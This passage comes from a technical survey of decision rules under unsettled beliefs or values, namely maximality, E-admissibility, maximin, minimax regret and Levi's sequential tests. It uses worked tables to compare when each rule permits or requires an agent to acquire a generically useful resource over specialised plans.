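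An agent's choices between pairs of options are thus a poor guide to its choices from longer menus. Someone might be willing to take a warehouse job over a law course, or over a place at the conservatoire, but reject the job when both courses are open. Under E-admissibility, a new plan can also rule out taking a resource even if some admissible function doesn't rank the plan higher, which cannot happen under maximality.

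### The verdict on a generic resource

The function with weight w assigns the better of the two plans a value equal to the larger of w and 1 − w. This value ranges from 0.5, when w = 0.5, to 0.75, when w is at either end of its range. So E-admissibility permits R if r is at least 0.5 and requires it if r is above 0.75.

| Value of r | Maximality | E-admissibility, all w from 0.25 to 0.75 | E-admissibility, only w = 0.25 and w = 0.75 |
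|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Forbids R | Forbids R | Forbids R |
| From 0.25 to just under 0.5 | Permits R | Forbids R | Forbids R |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.75 | Permits R | Permits R | Forbids R |
| Exactly 0.75 | Permits R | Permits R | Permits R |
| Above 0.75 | Requires R | Requires R | Requires R |

Between 0.25 and 0.5, E-admissibility rules out a resource that maximality permits, because it compares R under each function with the plan that function ranks highest. Under at least one function, a resource that is useful for everything must therefore be as good as the plan specialised for that function, and a moderately useful resource often is not.

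Even when w runs from 0 to 1, E-admissibility forbids R if it is worth less than 0.5, whereas maximality permits R at any value down to 0. If the agent leans towards one plan, R must be worth more. For example, when w is between 0.6 and 0.9, plan A is always better than plan B, and E-admissibility permits R only if it is worth at least 0.6.

The number of goals also affects whether E-admissibility permits acquiring a resource. Suppose an agent has ten goals and ten plans, each worth 1 for its own goal and 0 for the others. If equal weighting is admissible, every plan is worth 0.1 under it, so E-admissibility permits any resource worth at least 0.1 by every function. A generic resource must be worth more to be permitted when a few specialised plans cover most of what the agent cares about. But even with ten goals, E-admissibility requires the resource only if its value r is above the largest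 weight that any admissible function puts on a single goal.

E-admissibility agrees with maximality on bonuses in the two-plan example. Once A+ is available, no function can rank A best, so the rule forbids A however small the bonus is. This verdict is more secure than the verdict on R because it holds for any set of functions, convex or not.

### When the agent can toss a coin

The coin toss between A and B that beats R at r = 0.4 need not be fair. If the toss selects A with probability x, its value is 0.75 − 0.5x under the function with w = 0.25 and 0.25 + 0.5x under the function with w = 0.75. Both values exceed 0.4 for any x between 0.3 and 0.7.

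Seidenfeld and colleagues explain why such a toss exists, using a theorem Pearce proved in 1984. In a finite problem, if an option is not best under any probability function, then some random mixture of the available options is better than it in every state. Schervish and colleagues prove a version for a restricted set of probability functions. If the set is convex and closed (it includes its boundary), then for any option that E-admissibility forbids, some mixture of the permitted options is better by every function in the set.

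This explains why maximality and E-admissibility coincide for a closed convex set of functions when the menu contains every random mixture of its options. Walley had already proved this result for closed menus. If an option is not E-admissible, some mixture on the menu is better according to every admissible function, so maximality also rules out the option.

The result can fail if the set is not convex. Suppose that only the functions with w = 0.25 and w = 0.75 are admissible, and that r is 0.6. A coin toss would beat R on both functions only if its probability of selecting A were both below 0.3 and above 0.7, which is impossible. Maximality therefore permits R even when every possible toss is available. E-admissibility forbids both R and the fair toss, because each function assigns 0.75 to one of the plans.

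The set of admissible functions must also be closed for E-admissibility and maximality to permit the same options. Schervish and colleagues describe a convex set that lacks the part of its boundary where a certain option would tie for best. E-admissibility forbids that option, but maximality permits it because no mixture of options is better than it according to every function in the set.

The more often agents can randomise, the more this narrows the dispute. Levi reports that Walley thought it reasonable to assume that menus contain all mixtures. Levi considers such menus exceptional, and points out that if every menu were like this, nobody could face a choice between just two options. He is right that the assumption can't hold for every menu, but an agent with two plans and a random number generator can usually randomise between them, so the disagreement over R at r = 0.4 should arise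 less often than you would expect from the definitions.

### The axioms behind the two rules

One can also compare the rules by the general principles they satisfy, as *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) does for agents with a credal set and a settled utility scale. Its results apply to the two-plan example because the example works equally well with w as a probability.

Both rules satisfy a group of background conditions that De Bock calls Archimedean. Under these conditions, adding the same payoff to every option does not change which ones the agent rejects. A gamble guaranteed to pay at least some fixed positive amount is better than getting nothing, and combining favourable gambles gives another favourable gamble. If one option is strictly better than another, it remains better when its payoff is reduced by a small enough amount.

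Two further principles separate the rules:

- *Binariness:* an agent may choose an option from a menu exactly when it may choose that option in a pairwise choice against each of the others.
- *Mixing:* if an agent would reject an option from a menu with random mixtures added, it must also reject that option from the menu without them.

De Bock proves that a choice rule satisfies the background conditions and binariness exactly when it is maximality for some credal set. A rule satisfies the background conditions and mixing exactly when it is E-admissibility for some credal set. A rule that satisfies the background conditions, binariness and mixing maximises expected utility with a single probability function. So maximality and E-admissibility disagree about some finite menu whenever the credal set has more than one member.

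An agent with unsettled beliefs must therefore give up one of the two principles. Mixing can be defended, even though it rejects R at r = 0.4 because of a coin toss that may not be available. The toss is worth the average of A and B, so any function that values it above R must also value at least one of those plans above R. The toss shows that every function ranks some available plan above R. Binariness has no comparable defence, because it requires the agent to disregard this fact. For someone who accepts expected utility under each function, being willing to choose R over A alone and over B alone is a weak reason to choose it when both are available.

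*Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) drops a principle of this kind, a condition on mixtures of options that it calls convexity, because the condition is hard to reconcile with maximality. E-admissibility satisfies De Bock's mixing principle even when the set of functions is not convex, so his axioms do not settle whether the set should contain averages of its functions.

### Are averages of admissible functions admissible?

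When r is between 0.5 and 0.75, E-admissibility permits R if and only if the averages of the two endpoint functions are admissible.

In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) argues that they are. He imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on what to do about the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second and leaving at once last. Tony ranks them the other way round. They value the possible outcomes alike but disagree about how likely each is. To deliberate without begging the question, they suspend judgement where they disagree and reason from the views they share.

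Levi holds that probability judgements and utility functions are attitudes, which are neither true nor false. Suspending judgement therefore doesn't limit George and Tony to the two utility functions they started with, as it would limit them to two possibilities if they disagreed about a fact and agreed that one of them was right. George and Tony agree on some comparisons between options, and between lotteries over those options. Any expected-utility function that preserves all of these comparisons is a weighted average of George's and Tony's. Levi concludes that an open-minded agent should keep every such average, since it has no grounds for excluding any.

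Levi also thinks that convexity gives an attractive test for compromises. Let each leader's favourite option be worth 1 to him and his least favourite 0, and let the phased withdrawal be worth x to George and y to Tony. The withdrawal does best, relative to the alternatives, when the two leaders have equal weight, so no average ranks it best if x + y is below 1. E-admissibility then forbids it. Levi says that the rule forbids the withdrawal only when x and y are both below 0.5, but it also does so when x = 0.4 and y = 0.55, although Tony then places the withdrawal closer to his best option than to his worst.

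If all the averages of the endpoint utility functions are admissible, E-admissibility gives the same verdicts whatever scale each endpoint is on. Rescaling one endpoint changes the averages, which may make averaging seem more suspect for values than for beliefs. But the full set of rankings that the averages produce stays the same, because each ranking reappears at a different weight.

Seidenfeld and colleagues reject the convexity requirement and give a medical example. Treatment T1 works if the patient is not allergic, and T2 works if the patient is. T3 consists of giving T1 if the day is cloudy and T2 if it is sunny, for a fee of 0.01. The first expert puts the probability of an allergy at 0.4 and of sunshine at 0.2. The second puts them at 0.6 and 0.8. Both consider the weather irrelevant to the allergy. The expected utilities are as follows:

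| Treatment | First expert | Second expert | Equal average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| T2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| T3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

T3 is best under the average of the two experts' probabilities, although neither expert ranks it best. Under that average, the probability of an allergy is 0.5 overall and 0.56 if the day is sunny, but both experts think the allergy and the weather are unrelated. Convexity therefore permits a doctor to pay to make the treatment depend on the weather.

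T3 is in effect a generic resource with r = 0.55, so the example bears directly on the verdict about R. How damaging it is depends on what the set represents. If the doctor thinks one expert is right but doesn't know which, sunshine is evidence for the second expert, who also thinks an allergy more likely, so the weather is relevant and T3 is sensible. Levi could not easily give this reply, because he denies that probability judgements are true or false. If the set instead records two opinions that the doctor must respect, only the averaging connects the weather with the allergy, and the objection succeeds.

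Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish proved in 1989 that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no single probability-utility pair can yield a compromise strictly between their expected-utility functions that preserves all their shared preferences. Levi accepts the proof and responds by admitting all four combinations of the two people's probabilities and utilities. He requires the set of probabilities and the set of utilities each to be convex.

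In *Levi's Decision Theory*, a 1990 discussion note, Leeds denies that an agent is committed to every such combination. Levi (1999), in *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, traces his differences with these critics to the question of how far belief and value can be separated. Separation seems natural for one person, who can revise a forecast without changing any goals, but less natural for a committee, where combining one member's forecast with another's goals produces a point of view nobody holds.

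### What would settle the convexity question

Observing a particular agent's choices can settle part of the question. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for every probability function there is a menu from which E-admissibility permits all the options exactly when that function is in the set. For w = 0.5, the menu consists of A, B and R with r = 0.5. All three options are worth 0.5 under that function, and under any other function either A or B is worth more than R. So if an agent that follows E-admissibility is willing to choose R from this menu, the function with w = 0.5 must be admissible. Maximality provides no such test in this example because its verdicts depend only on the endpoints.

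*Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) shows how to find the probability functions compatible with a list of options that an agent definitely rejects. These functions need not form a convex set. For example, suppose an agent definitely rejects R at r = 0.6 from a menu that also contains A and B. Every admissible w must then be below 0.4 or above 0.6. If the agent still considers both A and B permissible, its set has members on each side of the gap and is not convex.

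A single choice can't establish this, because an agent that picks A once may have considered R permissible too. One would have to ask the agent what it rules out, or watch it make the same choice many times.

Evidence of this kind could show that an agent's set has a gap, but Levi could answer that the agent ought to close it. Levi admits that such disagreements about the standards of rationality are hard to resolve without begging the question. He suggests keeping the standards weak, and argues that convexity does so because it excludes fewer functions. But the same appeal supports maximality, which excludes fewer options, and Levi rejects the appeal in that case, so it cannot settle the matter by itself.

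Whether Levi's assumption fits depends on why the agent has several utility functions. A person torn between law and music has not settled how much of one to trade for the other. It would be strange for that person to take the weights 0.25 and 0.75 seriously but rule out everything in between, so the assumption fits, and a warehouse job with r = 0.6 is permissible. A committee that must act on the view of one of its two members has no intermediate weights, so E-admissibility forbids the same job, even though both members rank it second.

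## Maximin and regret rules: guarding against the worst admissible function

Maximin and minimax regret usually select a single option, whereas maximality and E-admissibility often permit several. Both maximin and minimax regret score an option by its worst case across the admissible functions. For maximin, the worst case is the option's lowest value, and for minimax regret, it is the option's largest shortfall from the best alternative.

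### The two rules

Maximin, as before, chooses the option whose lowest value across the set is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for the version with a credal set. Their agent has one utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability functions. It considers X at least as good as Y exactly when

min over p in C of E_p[u(X)] ≥ min over p in C of E_p[u(Y)].

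Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, proved a matching theorem for unsettled values. The probabilities are now known, and the minimum runs over a set U of utility functions:

min over u in U of E_X[u] ≥ min over u in U of E_Y[u].

Maccheroni has in mind a conservative person with no clear evaluation of the outcomes, who considers many expected utilities and goes by the worst.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of X under u is the highest value that u gives to any option in the menu, minus u(X). The rule chooses the option whose largest regret across the admissible utility functions is smallest.

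In the coin problem with six bets, minimax regret and maximin both select option 5, which pays 2.35 however the coin lands. Its largest regret is 0.53, which occurs when the chance of heads is 0.28 and option 2 is worth 2.88. Option 3 has the next-smallest maximum regret, 0.60. If the set is closed, minimax-regret choices, like maximin choices, are maximal but need not be E-admissible.

Troffaes points out that maximin, unlike the more permissive rules, usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing about the probabilities.

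### When the rules require a generic resource

In the two-plan example, plan A (worth w) and plan B (worth 1 − w) each have a lowest value of 0.25, so maximin requires choosing the generic resource R whenever its value r is above 0.25.

Minimax regret gives the same threshold. Plans A and B each have a largest regret of 0.5, which is how far A falls short of B at w = 0.25 and B falls short of A at w = 0.75. For r up to 0.75, the largest regret of R is 0.75 − r, which is less than 0.5 exactly when r is above 0.25.

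A fair coin toss between the plans is worth 0.5 under every function, and its largest regret is 0.25. If the agent can toss a coin and will follow the plan it selects, both rules require R only when r is above 0.5 and forbid it when r is below 0.5.

| Value of r | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maximin and minimax regret | The same two rules with a coin toss available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Forbids R | Forbids R | Forbid R | Forbid R |
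| Between 0.25 and 0.5 | Permits R | Forbids R | Require R | Forbid R |
| Between 0.5 and 0.75 | Permits R | Permits R | Require R | Require R |
| Above 0.75 | Requires R | Requires R | Require R | Require R |

No rule that respects unanimous preferences could favour R more strongly than maximin does. R is worth r by every function, so maximality forbids it only if some other option is worth more than r by every function, which means that the option's lowest value is above r. If no other option's lowest value reaches r, maximin requires R. Ties aside, maximin therefore requires an option with the same value by every function whenever maximality permits it.

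Under maximin, a more conflicted agent must take the resource at a lower r. If w runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, maximin requires R when r is above 0.4, but if w runs from 0 to 1, it requires R at any r above 0. Under maximality, more conflict instead widens the range of r in which the agent may take the resource or leave it.

Having more goals also favours acquiring resources. Suppose the agent has ten goals and a specialised plan for each, and every weighting of the goals is admissible. Each plan then has a lowest value of 0, so maximin requires the agent to acquire any resource with a positive value. If the agent can pick a plan at random, it gets an expected value of 0.1 by every function, so maximin requires acquiring the resource only if it is worth more than 0.1.

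Minimax regret supports R less consistently than maximin does. If the agent leans towards plan A, with w between 0.6 and 0.9, maximin requires choosing R whenever its value is above 0.6. Minimax regret requires this only above 0.75, because it also counts what the agent would lose by giving up plan A when w is high.

The choice under minimax regret also depends on which options are on the menu. At r = 0.4, with only plan A and R available, A's largest regret is 0.15 and R's is 0.35, so the rule chooses A. By symmetry, it chooses B when only B and R are available. But it chooses R when all three are available, because A and B then each have a largest regret of 0.5, while R's is still 0.35. E-admissibility does the opposite, permitting R in each pair but forbidding it when both plans are available.

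Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, set out the trade-off between maximin and minimax regret. Maximin satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option never changes how it ranks the others. But it satisfies the independence axiom only for mixtures with an option that has the same value in every state. Minimax regret satisfies the full independence axiom, but adding an option can change how it ranks the others unless the new option is never uniquely best. Plan B is uniquely best when w is low, so adding it can reverse the ranking of A and R. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses such changes in ranking to identify ambiguity from an agent's choices. An agent with a single utility function would never show them, because minimising regret would then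 be the same as maximising utility.

Both rules require a plan with a bonus over the same plan without it. Under both, a small bonus can also determine which career is required. If A+ is worth w + 0.1, its lowest value is 0.35 and plan B's is 0.25, so maximin requires A+ over B, whereas maximality permits either. If R is also available at r = 0.4, maximin requires R, but minimax regret requires A+ because its largest regret is 0.40, compared with 0.45 for R.

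### Why be cautious?

Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate maximin with Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment of 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and another holds 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People are typically indifferent between black and red in either urn but would rather bet on the first urn. No single probability function fits these preferences, since black and red would each need a probability below one half in the second urn. Maximin fits them if the person has a credal set for the second urn and ranks bets by their lowest chance of winning. A bet on the first urn is like R with r = 0.5, and the two bets on the second urn are like plans A and B.

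The statistician Abraham Wald recommended a rule of this kind in 1950 for experimenters who have no prior probabilities. Troffaes describes maximin as the best strategy in a game against nature, in which nature picks the probability function that hurts the agent most. This shows how pessimistic the rule is, because nature does not usually pick probabilities in response to what people choose.

It is less clear what an agent with unsettled values is being cautious about. A person who bets on the second urn may lose because it held few black balls, but when values are unsettled, later events need not show that u2 was the right utility function and u1 the wrong one.

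There are still two reasons for caution. The first is that tastes may change. In *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, Cerreia-Vioglio (2009) treats the functions in the set as tastes the agent might have in future. Someone who could become either a lawyer or a musician might take the warehouse job so that neither future self is badly off. The second is fairness. In *Partial Utilitarianism*, Danan (2022) associates choosing by the lowest individual utility with John Rawls and egalitarianism. A committee could adopt maximin to protect whichever member does worst, but a single person has no comparable duty to each of their own utility functions.

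Caution about values can also explain why someone would toss a coin. In Cerreia-Vioglio's example, a pessimist chooses between two outcomes of uncertain value, each good under the utility functions that make the other bad. Whichever outcome the pessimist picks, they expect it to be the bad one. A coin toss leaves a chance of the good one. Experiments give this some support. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho reviewed about twenty tests, and almost all found that people were not neutral between two equally attractive lotteries and a random mixture of them. In about half of the tests, most departures from neutrality fitted a preference for mixing.

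The strongest reason to doubt maximin is that it can let a tiny gain in the worst case outweigh much larger losses elsewhere. Suppose r = 0.26. Choosing R over plan A gains 0.01 at w = 0.25, but loses 0.24 at w = 0.5 and 0.49 at w = 0.75. Maximin still requires R. So does minimax regret, because R's maximum regret is 0.49 and A's is 0.50. Maximin can also lead an agent to refuse free information, which counts against it as a rule for a series of choices.

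### Caution as a way of completing preferences

A more systematic argument for maximin starts from the agent's incomplete preferences. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of rational preference. A preference is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. Objectively rational preferences may be incomplete. In the paper's model, X is objectively at least as good as Y when its expected utility is at least as high under every probability function in the set. But the agent must eventually choose, so its subjectively rational preferences are complete.

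Two principles connect the preferences:

- *Consistency:* if X is objectively at least as good as Y, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- *Default to certainty:* if an uncertain option is not objectively at least as good as a certain one, the agent strictly prefers the certain one.

Gilboa and colleagues prove that if the complete preferences are also transitive and continuous, these principles lead to maximin. Plan A illustrates the proof, with w now the probability of an event. Let s be the certain payoff that the agent considers as good as plan A. If s were above 0.25, plan A would be worth less than s under some admissible probability, and default to certainty would make the agent strictly prefer s. If s were below 0.25, plan A would still be worth at least 0.25 under every admissible probability, so by consistency the agent would consider it at least as good as a certain 0.25,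 which is better than s. Both cases contradict the assumption that the agent considers s as good as plan A, so s must be 0.25, the plan's lowest value.

The result gives maximin a clear rationale but cannot provide an independent reason to take a generic resource. For an agent with unsettled beliefs, R is a certain option. Default to certainty therefore directly implies that the agent should take R unless some plan is at least as good under every admissible probability. Anyone who doubts that R is the right choice at r = 0.26 has the same reason to doubt the principle.

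Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that caution of this kind is far more demanding than consistency, and that maximin inherits its extremity. If the agent drops the cautious principle but keeps the other axioms for maximin, it applies the rule to some subset of the original credal set. The threshold for R then depends on the subset:

- The full range, from 0.25 to 0.75, gives a threshold of 0.25.
- A range from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a threshold of 0.4.
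- The single value w = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.5.
- The single value w = 0.75 gives a threshold of 0.75.

So completing the preferences could produce any threshold from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on how cautious the agent is.

Hill suggests a way to decide how large the subset should be. An agent can limit itself to beliefs in which it has enough confidence given the stakes, as a government does when it bases climate policy on what is scientifically certain. Or it can use every belief it has, however tentative, as an entrepreneur does when following a hunch. Combined with maximin, the first strategy gives a wider set when more is at stake, so the agent would accept a less valuable R in an important choice than in a trivial one. An agent that follows hunches would have a higher threshold for accepting R.

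Danan extends the argument to values. He considers a society whose members each have a set of utility functions. Its default options are those with the same value by every function of every member. If the society takes such an option whenever it cannot unanimously establish that an alternative is at least as good, it follows a form of maximin. A weaker principle gives a rule that mixes the worst and best cases:

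α × (lowest value) + (1 − α) × (highest value), with α between 0 and 1.

In the two-plan example, this rule requires R when r is above 0.75 − 0.5α. The threshold is 0.25 for a wholly cautious agent (α = 1), 0.5 for one that weighs the worst and best cases equally (α = 0.5), and 0.75 for one that looks only at the best case (α = 0).

An agent needs a way to compare utility functions before it can say that one of Danan's default options has the same value under two of them. Sure payoffs don't raise this difficulty, because an agent with one utility function can tell whether a payoff is the same in every state.

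### Utility functions have no common zero or unit

Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change the preferences it represents. If an agent has only one utility function, such a change doesn't affect which options are best under maximin, because it alters the agent's expected utilities in the same way under every probability function. But if the agent has several utility functions, changing just one of them in this way can affect which options are best.

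Suppose only the two original functions, u1 and u2, are admissible, and R has a value of 0.4 under both. The table gives each option's value under u1 and then u2, and shows what happens when u2 is rescaled.

| Scale of u2 | Plan A | Plan B | R | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.4 | R | R |
| Add 5 | 1, 5 | 0, 6 | 0.4, 5.4 | A | R |
| Multiply by 10 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 0.4, 4 | R | B |

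In every row, u1 ranks A above R and R above B, and u2 ranks them in the reverse order. Each function also ranks all gambles over these options as its original version did. Yet adding 5 to u2 makes maximin select A, because the lowest value of every option now comes from u1 and the rule therefore follows u1's ranking.

Regret is a difference between two values of the same utility function, so adding a constant to that function doesn't change the regret. But multiplying u2 by ten makes every regret under u2 ten times as large. Plan A's largest regret becomes 10 and R's becomes 6, while B's stays at 1. Minimax regret chooses B for any multiplier above 5/3. Maximin still picks R in this row only because A and B are each worth 0 under one of the functions, and multiplying 0 leaves it at 0.

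Interval dominance has the same weakness in a milder form. If R were worth 1.2 by both functions on their original scales, its lowest value would be above either plan's highest, and interval dominance would require choosing it. After adding 5 to u2, R is worth 1.2 and 6.2, plan A is worth up to 5, and plan B is worth up to 6. The rule now permits all three, although R is still better than both plans by both functions. A poor choice of scale can only make interval dominance too permissive, because the rule rejects an option only when its highest value is below another's lowest, and such an option is worse than the other by every function on any scale.

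Once the set of admissible functions is fixed, changing the scale of any of them doesn't affect which options maximality and E-admissibility permit. Both rules compare options by one function at a time, and a change of scale preserves each function's ranking of the options. Scales still matter in deciding which averages are admissible.

Puppe and Schlag find a similar problem when the agent has one utility function but some states of the world are always better than others. A firm must choose between two actions before it knows whether there will be a recession or a boom. The first yields 0 in a recession and 20 in a boom, and the second yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks the second. If recessions can only yield 0 or 1, and booms 10, 20 or 25, maximin always ignores the boom. But the standard axioms for maximin, which John Milnor published in 1954, then also permit the opposite rule, which ignores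 the recession and picks the first action. One of Milnor's axioms says that the labels of the states should not matter, and this has no effect if no payoff is possible in both states.

Puppe and Schlag show that, with the weak independence condition added, the axioms single out maximin if the ranges of payoffs overlap. They also show that the axioms for minimax regret need this overlap, even though regret depends only on differences within a state. If u1 and u2 take the place of the recession and the boom, adding 5 to u2 removes the overlap. The values of the three options then run from 0 to 1 under u1 and from 5 to 6 under u2, and there is no principled reason to go by u1 alone, as maximin would.

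A defender of maximin can use Maccheroni's theorem to argue that the scales are not arbitrary, and this is a good reply if the aim is to describe an agent with complete preferences. In the theorem, the set of functions represents choices the agent already makes, so an agent that chooses R and one that chooses A have different complete preferences and are represented by different sets. The reply doesn't help an agent that knows only how each of its functions ranks the options and is deciding whether to take R. That agent needs to judge whether losing plan B would be as bad by u2 as losing plan A would be by u1.

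### Can normalisation supply a common scale?

One approach is to require every function to give a fixed outcome the same value, which is 1 in Cerreia-Vioglio's presentation of Maccheroni's model. This rules out adding 5 to a single function, but it does not fix the unit. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 1 under both functions, and we rescale u2 so that each value is a tenth as far from 1 as before. Under u2, plan A is then worth 0.9, R is worth 0.94, and plan B is still worth 1. Plan A is again the maximin choice, since its lowest value is now 0.9 and R's is 0.4.

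The agent could remove all of the freedom by fixing two points on each function, setting the worst option on the menu to 0 and the best to 1. In the example with two functions, this restores the original values however u2 was scaled, and both rules choose R. However, the result then depends on options nobody would choose. For example, the menu might also include an option Z, worth 0 by u1 and −9 by u2. R is better than Z by both functions, but adding Z stretches the range of u2 to 10. Rescaling u2 to run from 0 to 1 then puts plan A at 0.9 and R at 0.94, and both maximin and minimax regret choose plan A.

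Puppe and Schlag also discuss maximin joy, a less familiar rule that measures how far each option is above the worst on the menu. It chooses R in the example with two functions, whatever the scale of u2. Each plan is the worst option by one function, so its smallest margin is 0, while R's margin is always positive. However, adding Z changes this rule's choice too. On the original scales, plan A's smallest margin becomes 1 while R's stays at 0.4, so maximin joy chooses plan A.

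An agent can avoid this dependence on the menu by scaling each function between the worst and best of all possible outcomes. This assumes that the difference between those two outcomes matters equally under every function, which is hard to justify for law and music. If the function that favours music counts deafness as far worse than any career, all careers end up close together near the top of its scale. The function that favours law may have no such extreme, so it will usually give the lowest values and therefore decide the choice under maximin. Someone who dreads deafness would then be more likely to become a lawyer, even if neither career affects their hearing.

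### Using money as the yardstick

Instead of comparing utilities, the agent can ask each function to price an option in dollars. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, develop a theory of this kind for gambles over money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that a function v values exactly as much as the gamble, written c(X, v). Their agent scores a gamble by

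V(X) = the lowest c(X, v) across the functions v in the set.

For example, a person might value an even chance of $0 or $10,000 at between $3,500 and $4,500, depending on how risk-averse they think they should be. A cautious person would pay at most $3,500 for it.

This solves the problem of scale for such gambles. Multiplying v by ten or adding 5 to it changes the utilities of the gamble and the sure sum in the same way, so the certainty equivalent stays the same.

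The theory also explains a well-known pattern of choice. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 95 people chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and also between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. More than half took the certain $3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance of $4,000 in the second. Expected utility theory rules this out, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter.

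Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the pattern with just two functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. Under the first, the 80% chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,904, so the cautious agent takes the certain $3,000. In the second choice, x^0.8 gives the lower value for both gambles, about $535 for the 20% chance of $4,000 and $530 for the 25% chance of $3,000, so the agent switches to the gamble with the larger prize. Several later experiments found that such departures from expected utility are much rarer when neither option is certain, which fits the theory.

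Under the main axiom, negative certainty independence, an agent that considers a gamble at least as good as a sure sum must still do so after both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. A preference for the sure sum need not persist after mixing, so a sure sum can lose some of its appeal when it becomes part of a gamble. As with maximin over a credal set, one can reach the theory by completing an incomplete preference. If the agent takes a sure sum whenever at least one function gives the gamble a lower expected utility, then under mild conditions its complete preferences must follow the formula for V.

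Every function values a sure $3,000 at $3,000, so the agent's caution can lower the scores of other options but never the score of a sure sum. The agent therefore tends to prefer certainty when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, and money when choosing between money and something else.

Suppose a person is unsure how to weigh money against free time. One utility function values a week of leave at $1,000 and the other at $4,000. An employer offers either $20,000 or ten weeks of leave. In dollars, the leave is worth $10,000 by the first function and $40,000 by the second. The cautious choice is the money, because the leave might be worth only $10,000. But the person could just as well measure both offers in weeks. The money is then worth 20 weeks by the first function and 5 by the second. The cautious choice becomes the ten weeks of leave, because the money might be worth only 5 weeks.

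Both calculations are correct, and neither depends on the scales of the functions. Measuring in dollars makes the function that gives more weight to money decisive, since it puts the lowest price on everything else, and measuring in weeks does the same for the function that gives more weight to time. An option consisting only of the yardstick, whether dollars or weeks, has the same measured value under every function. Maximin therefore requires that option unless some alternative is at least as good by every function. If the yardstick is what the agent already has, the result is a bias towards keeping it. *Caution and reference effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) connects caution with the endowment effect, people's tendency to value things more once they own them.

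So using money as the yardstick builds in a preference for sure resources. An agent could defend the choice because it can exchange money for many other things. But the monetary value that each function assigns to a week of leave already reflects this, and the two values still differ.

The preference is also specifically for sure resources. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues assume that every function prefers more money to less, so their agent always accepts a sure gain that costs it nothing. Yet the person who values an even chance of $10,000 at between $3,500 and $4,500 would turn down that chance for a certain $3,600, giving up $1,400 on average. Such an agent would collect safe income but avoid many risky ventures that would, on average, leave it with more.

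## Rules that favour keeping options open or staying put

When several options survive E-admissibility or maximality, the agent still has to do something. Maximin avoids this problem by applying caution to the whole menu, but it can select an option that no admissible function ranks best. Three other proposals apply caution only where the functions disagree. Isaac Levi applies further tests to the E-admissible options, cautious deferral keeps the options open, and Truman Bewley's inertia rule keeps the status quo.

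### Levi's tests after E-admissibility

In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, Levi (1982) applies three tests in a fixed order. An option must first be E-admissible. If several are, the agent should favour one that reflects its suspended judgement between them, where such an option exists. From the options that remain, it should choose the one with the highest "security level", meaning the value of its worst case. An option that fails the first test is rejected however secure it is.

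Levi illustrates the security test with Miss Julie, who knows nothing about the abilities of the two players in a tennis match. Her admissible probabilities that player 1 will win run from 3/8 to 5/8. She can buy a bet that returns one unit of utility if player 1 wins and nothing otherwise. At a price below 3/8 only buying is E-admissible, and at a price above 5/8 only refusing is. Between those prices, both options are E-admissible. At a price of 0.5, she loses 0.5 in the worst case if she buys and nothing if she refuses, so the security test favours refusing.

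The worst case depends on how she divides up the possible outcomes. She could list the possible objective chances of player 1 winning and work out the expected payoff under each. If those chances run from 0.1 to 0.9, the worst case of buying is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and she still refuses. But if she treats "one of the players wins" as the only consequence, the value of the bet ranges from −0.125 to 0.125, and the test does not settle whether she should buy. Levi thinks it would be foolish to insist that one method is uniquely rational. He thinks the choice of method reflects the agent's values and commitments, much as the agent's utilities do.

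In the two-plan example, where plan A is worth w and plan B is worth 1 − w, E-admissibility permits the generic resource R once its value r reaches 0.5. If the agent uses each plan's lowest value, 0.25, as its security level, Levi's combined rule forbids R when r is below 0.5 and requires it when r is 0.5 or more. Maximin has nearly the same threshold when the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the plans. Levi's rule doesn't need the coin toss, but like maximin it needs a common scale when utilities are unsettled.

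Below 0.5, only A and B pass the first test, and their security levels are equal. Stewart's *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* studies cases like this, in which no further criterion applies or the remaining options tie on it. One example, taken from Jeff Helzner, uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. Bet f pays $3 on red or blue, bet g pays $3 on red or yellow, and h pays $1.50 whatever the colour. Whatever the mixture, at least one of f and g has an expected value of at least $2, so h is not E-admissible when all three are on the menu. f and g then tie on the security test, because either might pay nothing. Without g, however, f and h are both E-admissible, and the security test selects h. An agent that follows Levi may therefore take a safe resource when it has one risky plan available but refuse the same resource when it has two.

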